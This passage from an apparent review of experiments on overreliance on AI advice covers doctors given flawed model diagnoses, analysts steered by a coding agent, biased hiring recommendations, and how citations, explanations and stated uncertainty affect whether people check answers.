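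Participants with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers that would have been correct. In Study 2, average confidence without stakes was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

When money was at stake, participants in Study 3 did a little better. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they were right more often. But under this payment rule, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Participants with AI got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, a nominal loss of about 36 cents over six questions. People without AI would have lost about 3 cents.

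Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for deciding they know enough to respond. The results also fit a simpler account, in which the threshold stays the same and people believe they now know the answer. With an unchanged threshold, someone who is 74% confident, the average with AI and stakes in Study 2, should answer. The researchers argue that the effect can't be sensible delegation because the AI was nearly always wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. The stronger models the researchers tried all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly, so a participant used to such models had some reason to believe the AI's answers. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right.

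### When neither option is wrong

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an experiment in which the AI's advice was arbitrary but not wrong. The participants were specialists, so the experiment tested whether expertise protects people from this kind of influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian press report, describes 61 analysts with experience in causal inference (establishing cause and effect from data). They had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand its advisory programme. Fifty used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and eleven chose to work without it.

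During their work, the analysts made four choices, each between two defensible methods, such as measuring productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* reports that a secret coin flip determined which method the AI agent would argue for. The agent had instructions not to misrepresent the data and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

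The analysts chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. An analyst was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to use a method if the agent argued for it than if it argued for the alternative. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, and in 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one explanation of their choices, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Of those who answered a closing questionnaire, 52% thought that the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

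Both methods were reasonable, so following the agent was not overreliance in the strict sense, and an analyst with no firm view loses little by doing so. But many teams using the same model may make the same arbitrary choice and then treat their agreement as independent confirmation. The agent's effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When it favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of the analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% otherwise, a gap that could easily be chance with 50 people. The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to make the effect measurable, so it may be smaller in ordinary use. According to Mediafax, three of the 50 analysts with the agent made serious errors of method, compared with six of the eleven without it, but those eleven had less experience on average.

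A favourable opinion of an AI adviser doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. They rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations. But there were no statistically significant differences in average donations: £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

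The donations in the AI group and the group with no advice are compatible with anything from a cut of about £10, a third of the average donation, to a rise of about £1, so the result doesn't establish that the AI had no effect. The AI also gave people little advice to follow, since it affirmed what they were already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but it suggested an average of about £37 to participants, almost the same as the human advisers did. An adviser that adapts to its user can earn high ratings without changing the user's decision, whereas Shaw and Nave's chatbot kept to the answer in its hidden instructions. The donation results are therefore evidence against inferring reliance from trust ratings, but they don't show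 that people would resist advice that contradicted their own inclinations.

### From puzzles to real stakes

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy. In Study 1, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones, a ratio of 2.8. By the break-even formula, copying every answer would beat rejecting answers at those rates if the chatbot were right more than about 73% of the time. The bonus and feedback in Study 3 raised that limit from about 62% to 84%. The true limits are lower, because some people who rejected a wrong answer replaced it with another wrong one.

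The participants deferred too much to a chatbot that was right half the time. With a chatbot that solved 95% of the problems, people who behaved the same way would do better to accept every answer, and their larger mistake would be not consulting it. If participants had opened a 90% accurate chatbot as rarely as those in Study 1 did, they would have got only about 67% of the problems right, though they would presumably have used it more once they saw how good it was. They might also have caught a smaller share of its errors, as searchers in the experiments on rare targets missed a larger share of targets when there were fewer to find. The 80% acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to how often people accept the mistakes of a model that makes few.

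The tasks differ from real decisions in how much reason people have to check the advice and how easily they can do so. A wrong answer cost participants at most 20 cents and a lottery ticket, so someone deciding about her own savings has far more reason to check. But a careful person can verify the price of the ball in a minute, whereas a patient usually has no comparable test for advice about a blood thinner. Larger stakes would make people more willing to look for errors but no better at finding them. Trials with physicians can test whether training improves that ability.

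A single session also can't show what happens to people who act on the advice. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Luettgau and colleagues, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, for the claim that many people report following personal advice from chatbots. Well-being is a useful outcome to measure for decisions about a job or a relationship, where researchers can't determine in advance which advice is right. Measuring it also changes what counts as a failure, because people can follow advice with no identifiable error and be no better off.

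## Trials with doctors and other professionals

Doctors can check a model's diagnosis against their years of practice, and some have also taken courses on how language models go wrong. This experience and training should help them reject bad advice. To test this, researchers give doctors written descriptions of patients, called vignettes, along with a model's suggestions, and sometimes plant errors in the suggestions.

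### Flawed diagnoses for trained doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues in *NEJM AI*, reports the most direct test. The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. Half the doctors, chosen at random, could consult GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the model was optional, and the doctors could also use their ordinary reference sources. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

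The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), explains the scoring. For each case, a doctor named three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. A plausible diagnosis earned one point. Findings, next steps and the final diagnosis earned one point if partly right and two if fully right. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in, and the total was converted to a percentage. A doctor who chose the wrong disease could therefore still earn many points for sensible reasoning.

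Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on the main score, and doctors given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. On the final pick alone, the groups averaged 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed recommendations lowered the main score by about 28 points and the final-pick score by about 37 in the cases with errors.

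No group in the trial worked without the model, so doctors who received wrong advice could only be compared with doctors who received good advice. Even a doctor who spotted every error would have lacked the help that the other group received. In Shaw and Nave's first study, the benefit of right advice made up more than half of the gap between right and wrong advice. The doctors' 14-point gap probably also combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of wrong advice, in unknown proportions. Because every doctor was trained, the trial shows that wrong advice still had a large effect after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training reduced that effect.

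The sample was small, although the interval is far from zero. The high frequency of errors in the trial is a bigger obstacle to applying the result in a clinic. If each error lowers the score on that case by 28 points, a model that errs in one case in twenty would lower the average score by only 1.4 points. But each error may lower the score more when errors are rare, because a doctor who sees errors in three of six cases is more likely to become suspicious.

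The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammogram study with evidence on the effect of experience. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
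|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestions were right, the least experienced radiologists did almost as well as the most experienced. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong. A hospital that checked its radiologists' accuracy only while the system was working well would learn little about which of them could catch its mistakes. The system was simulated, and it suggested a category without the fluent explanation a language model would supply.

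### Doctors who gained little from a better model

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that performs better than they do. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors conventional resources and gave half of them access to an unaltered GPT-4 as well. The median score per case, on a rubric much like the one in the Pakistani trial, was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The confidence interval for this 2-point difference ran from −4 to 8, so the trial couldn't establish any benefit. Yet the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it (confidence interval 2 to 30).

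A second trial from the same period gave a better result on a different kind of task. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors made management decisions (about tests and treatment), which often have no single right answer. For example, a patient with a two-centimetre lung nodule may be better suited to an immediate biopsy if they are unlikely to return, or to a scan if they want to avoid a procedure. The researchers based the five cases on real patients and revealed the information in stages.

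Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for doctors with only conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). Those with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Adjusting for the extra time reduced their advantage to 5.4 points, and adjusting separately for answer length reduced it to 3.7. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, nearly the same as the doctors who used it, but that comparison uses only 25 answers from the model, and its interval includes gaps of seven to nine points in either direction.

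The rubric gave credit for right answers without penalising wrong ones. A doctor who copied three good suggestions and two bad ones could therefore score as well as one who copied only the good ones, so the trial measures the use of right output much better than it measures overreliance. Separate ratings of potential harm differed little with and without GPT-4. The likelihood of harm was rated high for 4.2% of responses with GPT-4 and 2.9% without it, and medium for 8.5% with GPT-4 and 11.4% without it.

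### How both failures arise in one profession

Doctors trusted the model too much in the Pakistan trial and too little in Goh's trial. Both failures can occur when doctors are equally likely to accept right and wrong recommendations. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor accepts 70% of its recommendations whether they are right or wrong. She will reject 270 right recommendations and accept 70 wrong ones. If someone persuades her to accept 90%, she will reject only 90 right ones but accept 90 wrong ones. Telling her to trust the model more, or less, therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, she has to get better at recognising which recommendations are wrong.

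The trials were also designed to reveal different failures. Goh and colleagues used a strong model without planted errors, so the main mistake their doctors could make was using it too little. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of one group's cases, which gave that group many chances to rely on the model too much.

Some of the unused benefit in Goh's trial may have come from how the doctors questioned the model rather than from underreliance. In the management trial, the research team wrote the prompts for the model-alone answers, while the doctors typed their own questions into ChatGPT. If Goh's doctors asked narrow questions, they may never have seen, and so never had the chance to reject, the answers that gave the model its high score. The Pakistani doctors received finished recommendations, so they didn't have to work out what to ask, but this also makes a wrong diagnosis easier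 to copy.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from a model after AI-literacy training. If the training works by making doctors more willing to use the model, it could also expose them to more of its errors. In a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested an intervention meant to help doctors match their scrutiny of a model's answers to the accuracy of those answers.

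### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In a vignette study, doctors usually don't learn what happened to the patient. Perhaps they would stop following a faulty system if they saw its predictions fail. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

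The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues define the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
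|---|---|---|
| Drug given, "high sensitivity" | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| Drug given, "low sensitivity" | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating, both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the label led to fewer recoveries. If the average physician had treated both groups at the higher rate, about ten more of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients would have received the drug, and about five more would have recovered.

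By following the label, physicians also missed the evidence against it. In the first experiment, a typical physician left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. A physician who assumed the AI had been validated could reasonably have kept some trust in it after seeing so few untreated patients. The ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse, because a typical physician saw about 25 untreated patients, most of whom recovered, and still rated a useless drug as moderately effective. In both experiments, the ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70, which was also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have judged the drug by how many patients recovered after taking it, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway.

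The physicians' view of the AI's reliability did not significantly predict how often they gave the drug, another case in which a measure of trust was a poor guide to reliance. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 with members of the public, so medical training seems to have offered little protection on this task. However, the physicians lacked most of the information doctors normally have. They had no patient histories, no experience of the disease, and no information about whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification could be sensible in those circumstances. They recruited the participants online and relied on them to report their profession truthfully.

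### Recruiters and bankers

In hiring, a reviewer may have no identifiable error to catch. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, 528 people had four minutes to choose three of five applicants for each job. One applicant was plainly unqualified. The other four were similarly qualified, and their names and club memberships indicated that two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Simulated AI recommendations favoured one racial group to varying degrees.

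For high-status jobs, participants without AI chose a majority of White candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, modelled on how real language models ranked the résumés, it favoured White candidates about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. In some conditions, even participants who said the recommendations were poor changed their choices. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations, of the kind employers use in bias training, chose candidates who defied stereotypes up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

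The participants were online workers, many with little hiring experience, so the finding that experience made no difference is weak evidence about professional recruiters. The design also made the AI unusually influential, because there were four similar candidates for three places and its recommendation broke the tie. Any shortlist of qualified candidates was defensible, so the discrimination becomes visible only across many shortlists. A manager who approves shortlists one at a time could have good reasons for each and still pass on the AI's bias.

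Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. According to the European Commission's summary, they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. An earlier account by the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) describes them as largely ignoring the AI's advice. Like the doctor who accepts 70% of all advice, they had difficulty telling good advice from bad, though they accepted less of it. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to a later EU Policy Lab account (2025).

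*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2021 field experiment in which 27 bankers at a large German savings bank advised on personal loans as investments. Before making a final recommendation, each banker saw a risk rating from an AI that predicted loan defaults and had no language abilities. The bankers' recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases and were 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. For a yes-or-no recommendation, these figures imply that the bankers corrected the AI on about 13 of every 100 loans and replaced its correct answer with a wrong one on about 16. The bankers were clearly using their own judgement, but it did not make the advice more accurate. By contrast, recruiters in a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, which Yang and colleagues cite, screened résumés worse because they trusted a high-performing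 AI too much.

Involving a banker did make the advice more persuasive. Yang and colleagues then gave 130 of the bank's customers advice on ten loans, with real money at stake for some of them. On the four loans for which the AI alone and the banker with AI gave identical advice, customers followed it 68% of the time if it came from the AI and 79% if a banker had been involved. Presenting the joint advice as the banker's alone made no significant difference. In an online follow-up experiment, the researchers traced the effect mainly to emotional trust in the adviser and found no evidence that people expected the banker to improve the AI's accuracy. The customers earned more by following the advice, but a banker's approval would presumably make bad advice more persuasive too.

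## Experiments on citations, explanations and stated uncertainty

The savings bank's customers were more willing to follow advice when a banker was involved, although the banker did not make it more accurate. A citation in a language model's answer can have the same effect, but it also gives the reader something to check. Suppose a patient asks whether her painkiller is safe with a blood thinner, and the model says yes and adds a link. Opening the link to see whether the page agrees should help her reject a wrong answer. If she doesn't open it but takes it as a sign that the answer is sound, the link makes a wrong answer as believable as a right one.

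### Links as a signal

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot running GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Each citation was a numeral that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. In some groups the addresses came from a Google search on the answer, and in others they were picked at random from searches on other people's questions.

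Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant, so a single citation produced nearly all of the increase. Ding and colleagues write that the increase held even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is weak. In their regression, having a citation added 0.39 points and having a random one subtracted 0.27, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 for random citations. A gain that small could easily be chance with groups of this size. The analysis also treats ten ratings by the same person as independent, which makes all the differences look more certain than they are.

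It is odd that trust was lower with random citations. Participants could not tell a random citation from a relevant one without moving the mouse over it, and they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). So few checks can hardly have lowered average trust by a quarter of a point, especially since people who had uncovered a random link did not trust later answers less. Part of the gap is probably a chance difference between the groups. For the nine in ten cited answers that nobody checked, any effect on trust must have come from the presence of a citation.

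### Explanations and sources beside wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured reliance on answers that were wrong half the time, whereas Ding and colleagues measured trust and planted no errors. The 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions that most people get wrong unaided, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta supplied an answer with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The explanations gave the kind of supporting detail that chatbots add by default, which does not necessarily describe how the model reached its answer.

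| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answer accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions whose wrong answer sounds plausible. Explanations alone raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers almost to the level seen with neither.

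Which display leads to the most correct decisions depends on how often the model is right. At the rates in the table, people would make more correct decisions with sources alone if the model is right less than about 57% of the time, and with sources and an explanation if it is right more often than that. With a model that is right 90% of the time, people would decide correctly about 74% of the time with sources and an explanation and 69% with sources alone, simply because the explanation would lead them to accept more of the model's answers.

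Explanations can also expose an error. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People accepted 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of the consistent ones. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, people accepted most of the self-contradictory answers, even though reading the full explanation was enough to find the contradiction.

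The two experiments can be reconciled. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of how well it had justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. This increase agrees with Ding and colleagues' result, but fewer people accepted the wrong answer, because some had opened the links and found that the pages contradicted Theta. Links can therefore raise readers' average opinion of a wrong answer while letting a minority reject it. Ding and colleagues could observe only the first effect, because they asked for trust ratings and gave their participants no wrong answer to reject.

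### Who opens the links

In Kim and colleagues' study, participants opened at least one link for 25.8% of the answers that included links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one every time. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT on a video call, and they opened sources 63.8% of the time. Being watched probably accounts for part of the difference.

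When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who left the links closed and 19.5% for those who were shown no links. Nearly two thirds of those who opened a link still gave the wrong answer, although the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They may have failed to find the figure they needed on the page. People who opened links spent about a minute more per question (2.1 minutes instead of 1.1).

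In Ding and colleagues' data, participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. The researchers take this as evidence that people check what they already distrust, following the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. But participants rated each answer after they had the chance to check its citations, so what they saw may also have lowered their trust. A difficult or important question could also have caused both the doubt and the checking.

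Kim and colleagues' results suggest that doubt leads people to open links and that opening links also adds to their doubt. People who had opened a link rated Theta's justification lower than people who had not, by 0.25 points when Theta was right and 0.79 when it was wrong. If these gaps arose only because doubtful people were more likely to open links, they should be about equal, unless the wrong answers also looked more doubtful. In this experiment, the wrong answers looked more plausible. The extra half point probably reflects what people found on the linked page. To settle the question, researchers would have to choose at random who opens the link.

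The effort of following a link may explain why so few people do. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check and put the evidence in the same window. An AI judged each claim true or false, and it was wrong about half of them. Participants could click to reveal each of the two documents behind its verdict, then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. 64% of them opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

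Warren and colleagues' participants used the AI's right verdicts 73.4% of the time, the same rate at which Kim and colleagues' participants accepted right answers with sources alone. But they declined 64.3% of the wrong verdicts, about twice the 31.8% of wrong answers that Kim and colleagues' participants rejected. Easier access to the evidence is one plausible reason. However, Kim and colleagues picked questions with misleading answers, and Warren and colleagues' participants could choose "do more research", which is easier than committing to the opposite answer. Warren and colleagues also changed their task after early testers read the documents and ignored the AI, so reading the evidence already came naturally in their setting.

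Their experiment also compared explanations. One group saw reasons for the AI's verdict, another saw reasons for its degree of certainty, such as a conflict between the documents, and a third saw neither. The three groups used wrong verdicts 39.5%, 32.1% and 35.5% of the time, with no statistically significant differences. Explanations made people less likely to open every document. In the two groups that saw one, 57% and 55% did so, compared with 83% in the group that didn't. Many people seem to have used the explanation as a summary of the evidence, which works only if the summary is accurate.

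As in the other two experiments, people who trusted the AI less relied more on the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that reprints this experiment, reports a correlation of .425 between participants' trust ratings and how often they used the AI's verdict. Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations between trust and agreement within each group. These can hardly be right if the overall correlation is positive and the groups trusted the AI about equally. They are probably mislabelled, because they average −.29, the same as the overall correlation between trust and use of the evidence.

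### Whether the source supports the claim

Kim and colleagues checked that their links were real and relevant, but people who use deployed systems have no such guarantee. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people judge answers from four AI search engines. Citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they accompanied.

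In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. The two audits counted different things, so the figures don't show whether citations improved between them. The developers have since replaced the models tested in both.

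Readers who open a citation will find out if it doesn't support its claim, as judges did when they looked up cases that a chatbot had invented. But most people given links in these experiments didn't open them, and an unopened citation will make readers trust an answer more even when the citation doesn't support it. Adding links to a system that cites badly could therefore increase overreliance. No experiment described here tested this directly, because Kim and colleagues used good sources and Ding and colleagues planted no wrong answers.

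### Warnings that track errors and warnings that don't

A model can also state its uncertainty in words, which readers can notice without effort. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions and gave most of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. Some answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…". People who saw these phrases agreed with the AI less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

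The researchers attached the phrases to answers at random, so the phrases did not indicate which answers were wrong. The gain probably came from how people responded, for instance by opening a linked source or reconsidering an answer that already seemed doubtful. It is less clear that expressing doubt at random would help outside an experiment, where a model is right far more often and a person has less reason to study each answer.

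The break-even formula gives the condition. Suppose a warning appears on a share *w* of the model's wrong answers and a share *v* of its right ones, and users reject any answer that carries it more often by some fixed amount. In a yes-or-no decision with a model that is right with probability *a*, the warning raises accuracy only if

w/v > a/(1 − a)

If a model is right 90% of the time, a warning must appear on wrong answers at nine times the rate it appears on right ones before a warned answer is as likely to be wrong as right. A disclaimer on every answer appears at the same rate on both, so users who respond by rejecting more answers indiscriminately will do worse with any model that is right more than half the time.

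Users who respond to a warning by checking the answer needn't lose accuracy, but they still need to check the answers that contain errors. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a user checks only the 100 answers that carry a warning, she will check about ten of the wrong answers if the warnings are random, and fifty if half of the warnings fall on errors. In the second case, the other fifty wrong answers carry no warning, and she may accept them for that reason.

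Models' own expressions of doubt have a poor record on this measure. Kim and colleagues' 2024 paper cites earlier work in which models' confident and doubtful phrases matched their accuracy badly. Users nevertheless respond strongly to the wording. *Relying on the Unreliable*, also from 2024, lists how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
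|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

Every percentage in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the smaller gaps mean little, but the gap between 0% and 92% is too large to dismiss. A developer could greatly increase reliance on a model by training it to sound confident, without changing any of its answers.

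Stating certainty as a number has a similar effect. Warren and colleagues tested an AI that displayed its certainty as a percentage. They balanced high and low certainty across right and wrong verdicts, so the percentage was unrelated to accuracy. Participants used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

More detailed uncertainty signals may make matters worse. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with fixed answers from a language model, half of them wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, a third saw uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information. No display reliably improved accuracy. Shading words made people agree with the AI more. The whole-answer score and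 the diagram left agreement unchanged but made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did less checking, such as searching the web or opening the links provided.

The shading reflected the probability the model assigned to each word, which is a poor guide to truth. A model may split probability between "doctor" and "physician", so that either word gets a low score, and then assign a high probability to a false dose. A reader who sees a white background behind the dose may take it as confirmed. The experiment can't show that finer detail was itself the cause, because the displays also differed in how they estimated uncertainty and how they presented it visually. Villavicencio and colleagues also chose typical signals rather than accurate ones, so their results don't rule out a benefit from signals that identify errors well.

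General warnings about risk seem to affect how people feel about using a model. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared a generic disclaimer with four fuller ways of describing the risks of using language models for health information. People who saw the fuller descriptions were generally less comfortable relying on a model instead of a search engine, especially for medical questions. People still preferred the model for emotional companionship, whichever warning they had seen. Explaining how the models work made no significant difference to trust. People may be right to feel less comfortable in general, but the patient with the painkiller still has to work out whether this particular answer is wrong.

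### An assistant that stays silent or asks first

A model can abstain, or withhold an answer, instead of warning that the answer is doubtful. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised on either every decision or only some. The selective AI had a stated policy on when it would advise, but the researchers chose at random when it abstained. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the AI was selective, while people who didn't tended to accept less.

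Self-described experts who received advice every time accepted less of it as the session went on. The decline was slower for those who sometimes received no advice. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion. Going without advice did not relieve less confident users, because they then had to make a decision they found hard on their own.

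All the advice in this experiment was sound, so greater acceptance could only help. In ordinary use some advice is wrong, and users who believe the AI gives advice only when that advice is reliable have less reason to check it. Their belief is justified if the AI mostly withholds advice that would have been wrong. If it withholds advice at random, the remaining advice contains the same proportion of errors as before, and users who accept more of it will also accept more errors.

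Assistants increasingly ask the user a question or two before they answer. This can improve the answer, but *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that it also makes people less careful with that answer. The 180 participants made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment, each with fixed requirements. Each participant received three recommendations, two of which each broke one requirement. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendation then followed those preferences.

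Participants who had answered the assistant's questions spent less time on the recommendation, asked for fewer changes and more often accepted it as it stood, including when it broke a requirement. They were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they did not trust the assistant more in general. They were also more likely to accept an error on a topic that a question had covered. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to fit the lock herself and respect her choice, but propose an installation date after her deadline, so the installation plan looked tailored to her even though the date was wrong.

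Some of the reduced scrutiny may be reasonable, since an answer that reflects someone's preferences needs fewer changes. But accepting a broken requirement is not reasonable, because participants could have caught it by comparing the recommendation with their instructions. In a pilot study of 21 people, errors were much harder to catch when finding them meant consulting a source. Six people noticed a broken requirement, but only one noticed a statement that contradicted its source, although every paragraph had a button that opened the source material. Zheng and colleagues left factual errors out of the main experiment because so few people found them.

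### Making a citation cheap to check

As models improve, checking their output becomes less worthwhile, so it has to get easier if people are to keep doing it. None of these experiments varied the parts of a citation one at a time, but together they suggest what people spend effort on when they check.

Kim and colleagues put three links at the end of each answer without saying which claim each one supported. To check the answer about Brazil, a reader had to choose a link, find Brazil's population on a long page, find South America's on another, and compare them. If a citation had shown both figures, 213 million and about 440 million, beside the claim, the reader would only have had to divide one by the other. Each claim should therefore have its own linked citation that shows the exact passage, so that a reader who doubts one sentence in five paragraphs can check that sentence alone.

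The passage also needs a date. A guideline on blood thinners can support a claim word for word and still be out of date, and a reader who finds the matching sentence would have no reason to look further. Readers also want to know who wrote the passage. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of their sources, and participants tried to guess how reliable the documents were from their style and whether they contained statistics, which anyone can make up.

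A passage the model selects can mislead by what it leaves out. One claim in Warren and colleagues' experiment, taken from a meme that quoted a real text, was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The original text said this only of badly placed windmills, and explained that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. A reader shown only the quoted words would have found them in the source and accepted a false claim. The citation therefore has to open the passage in its place on the page, with the sentences around it.

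## Experiments on methods that make people check advice

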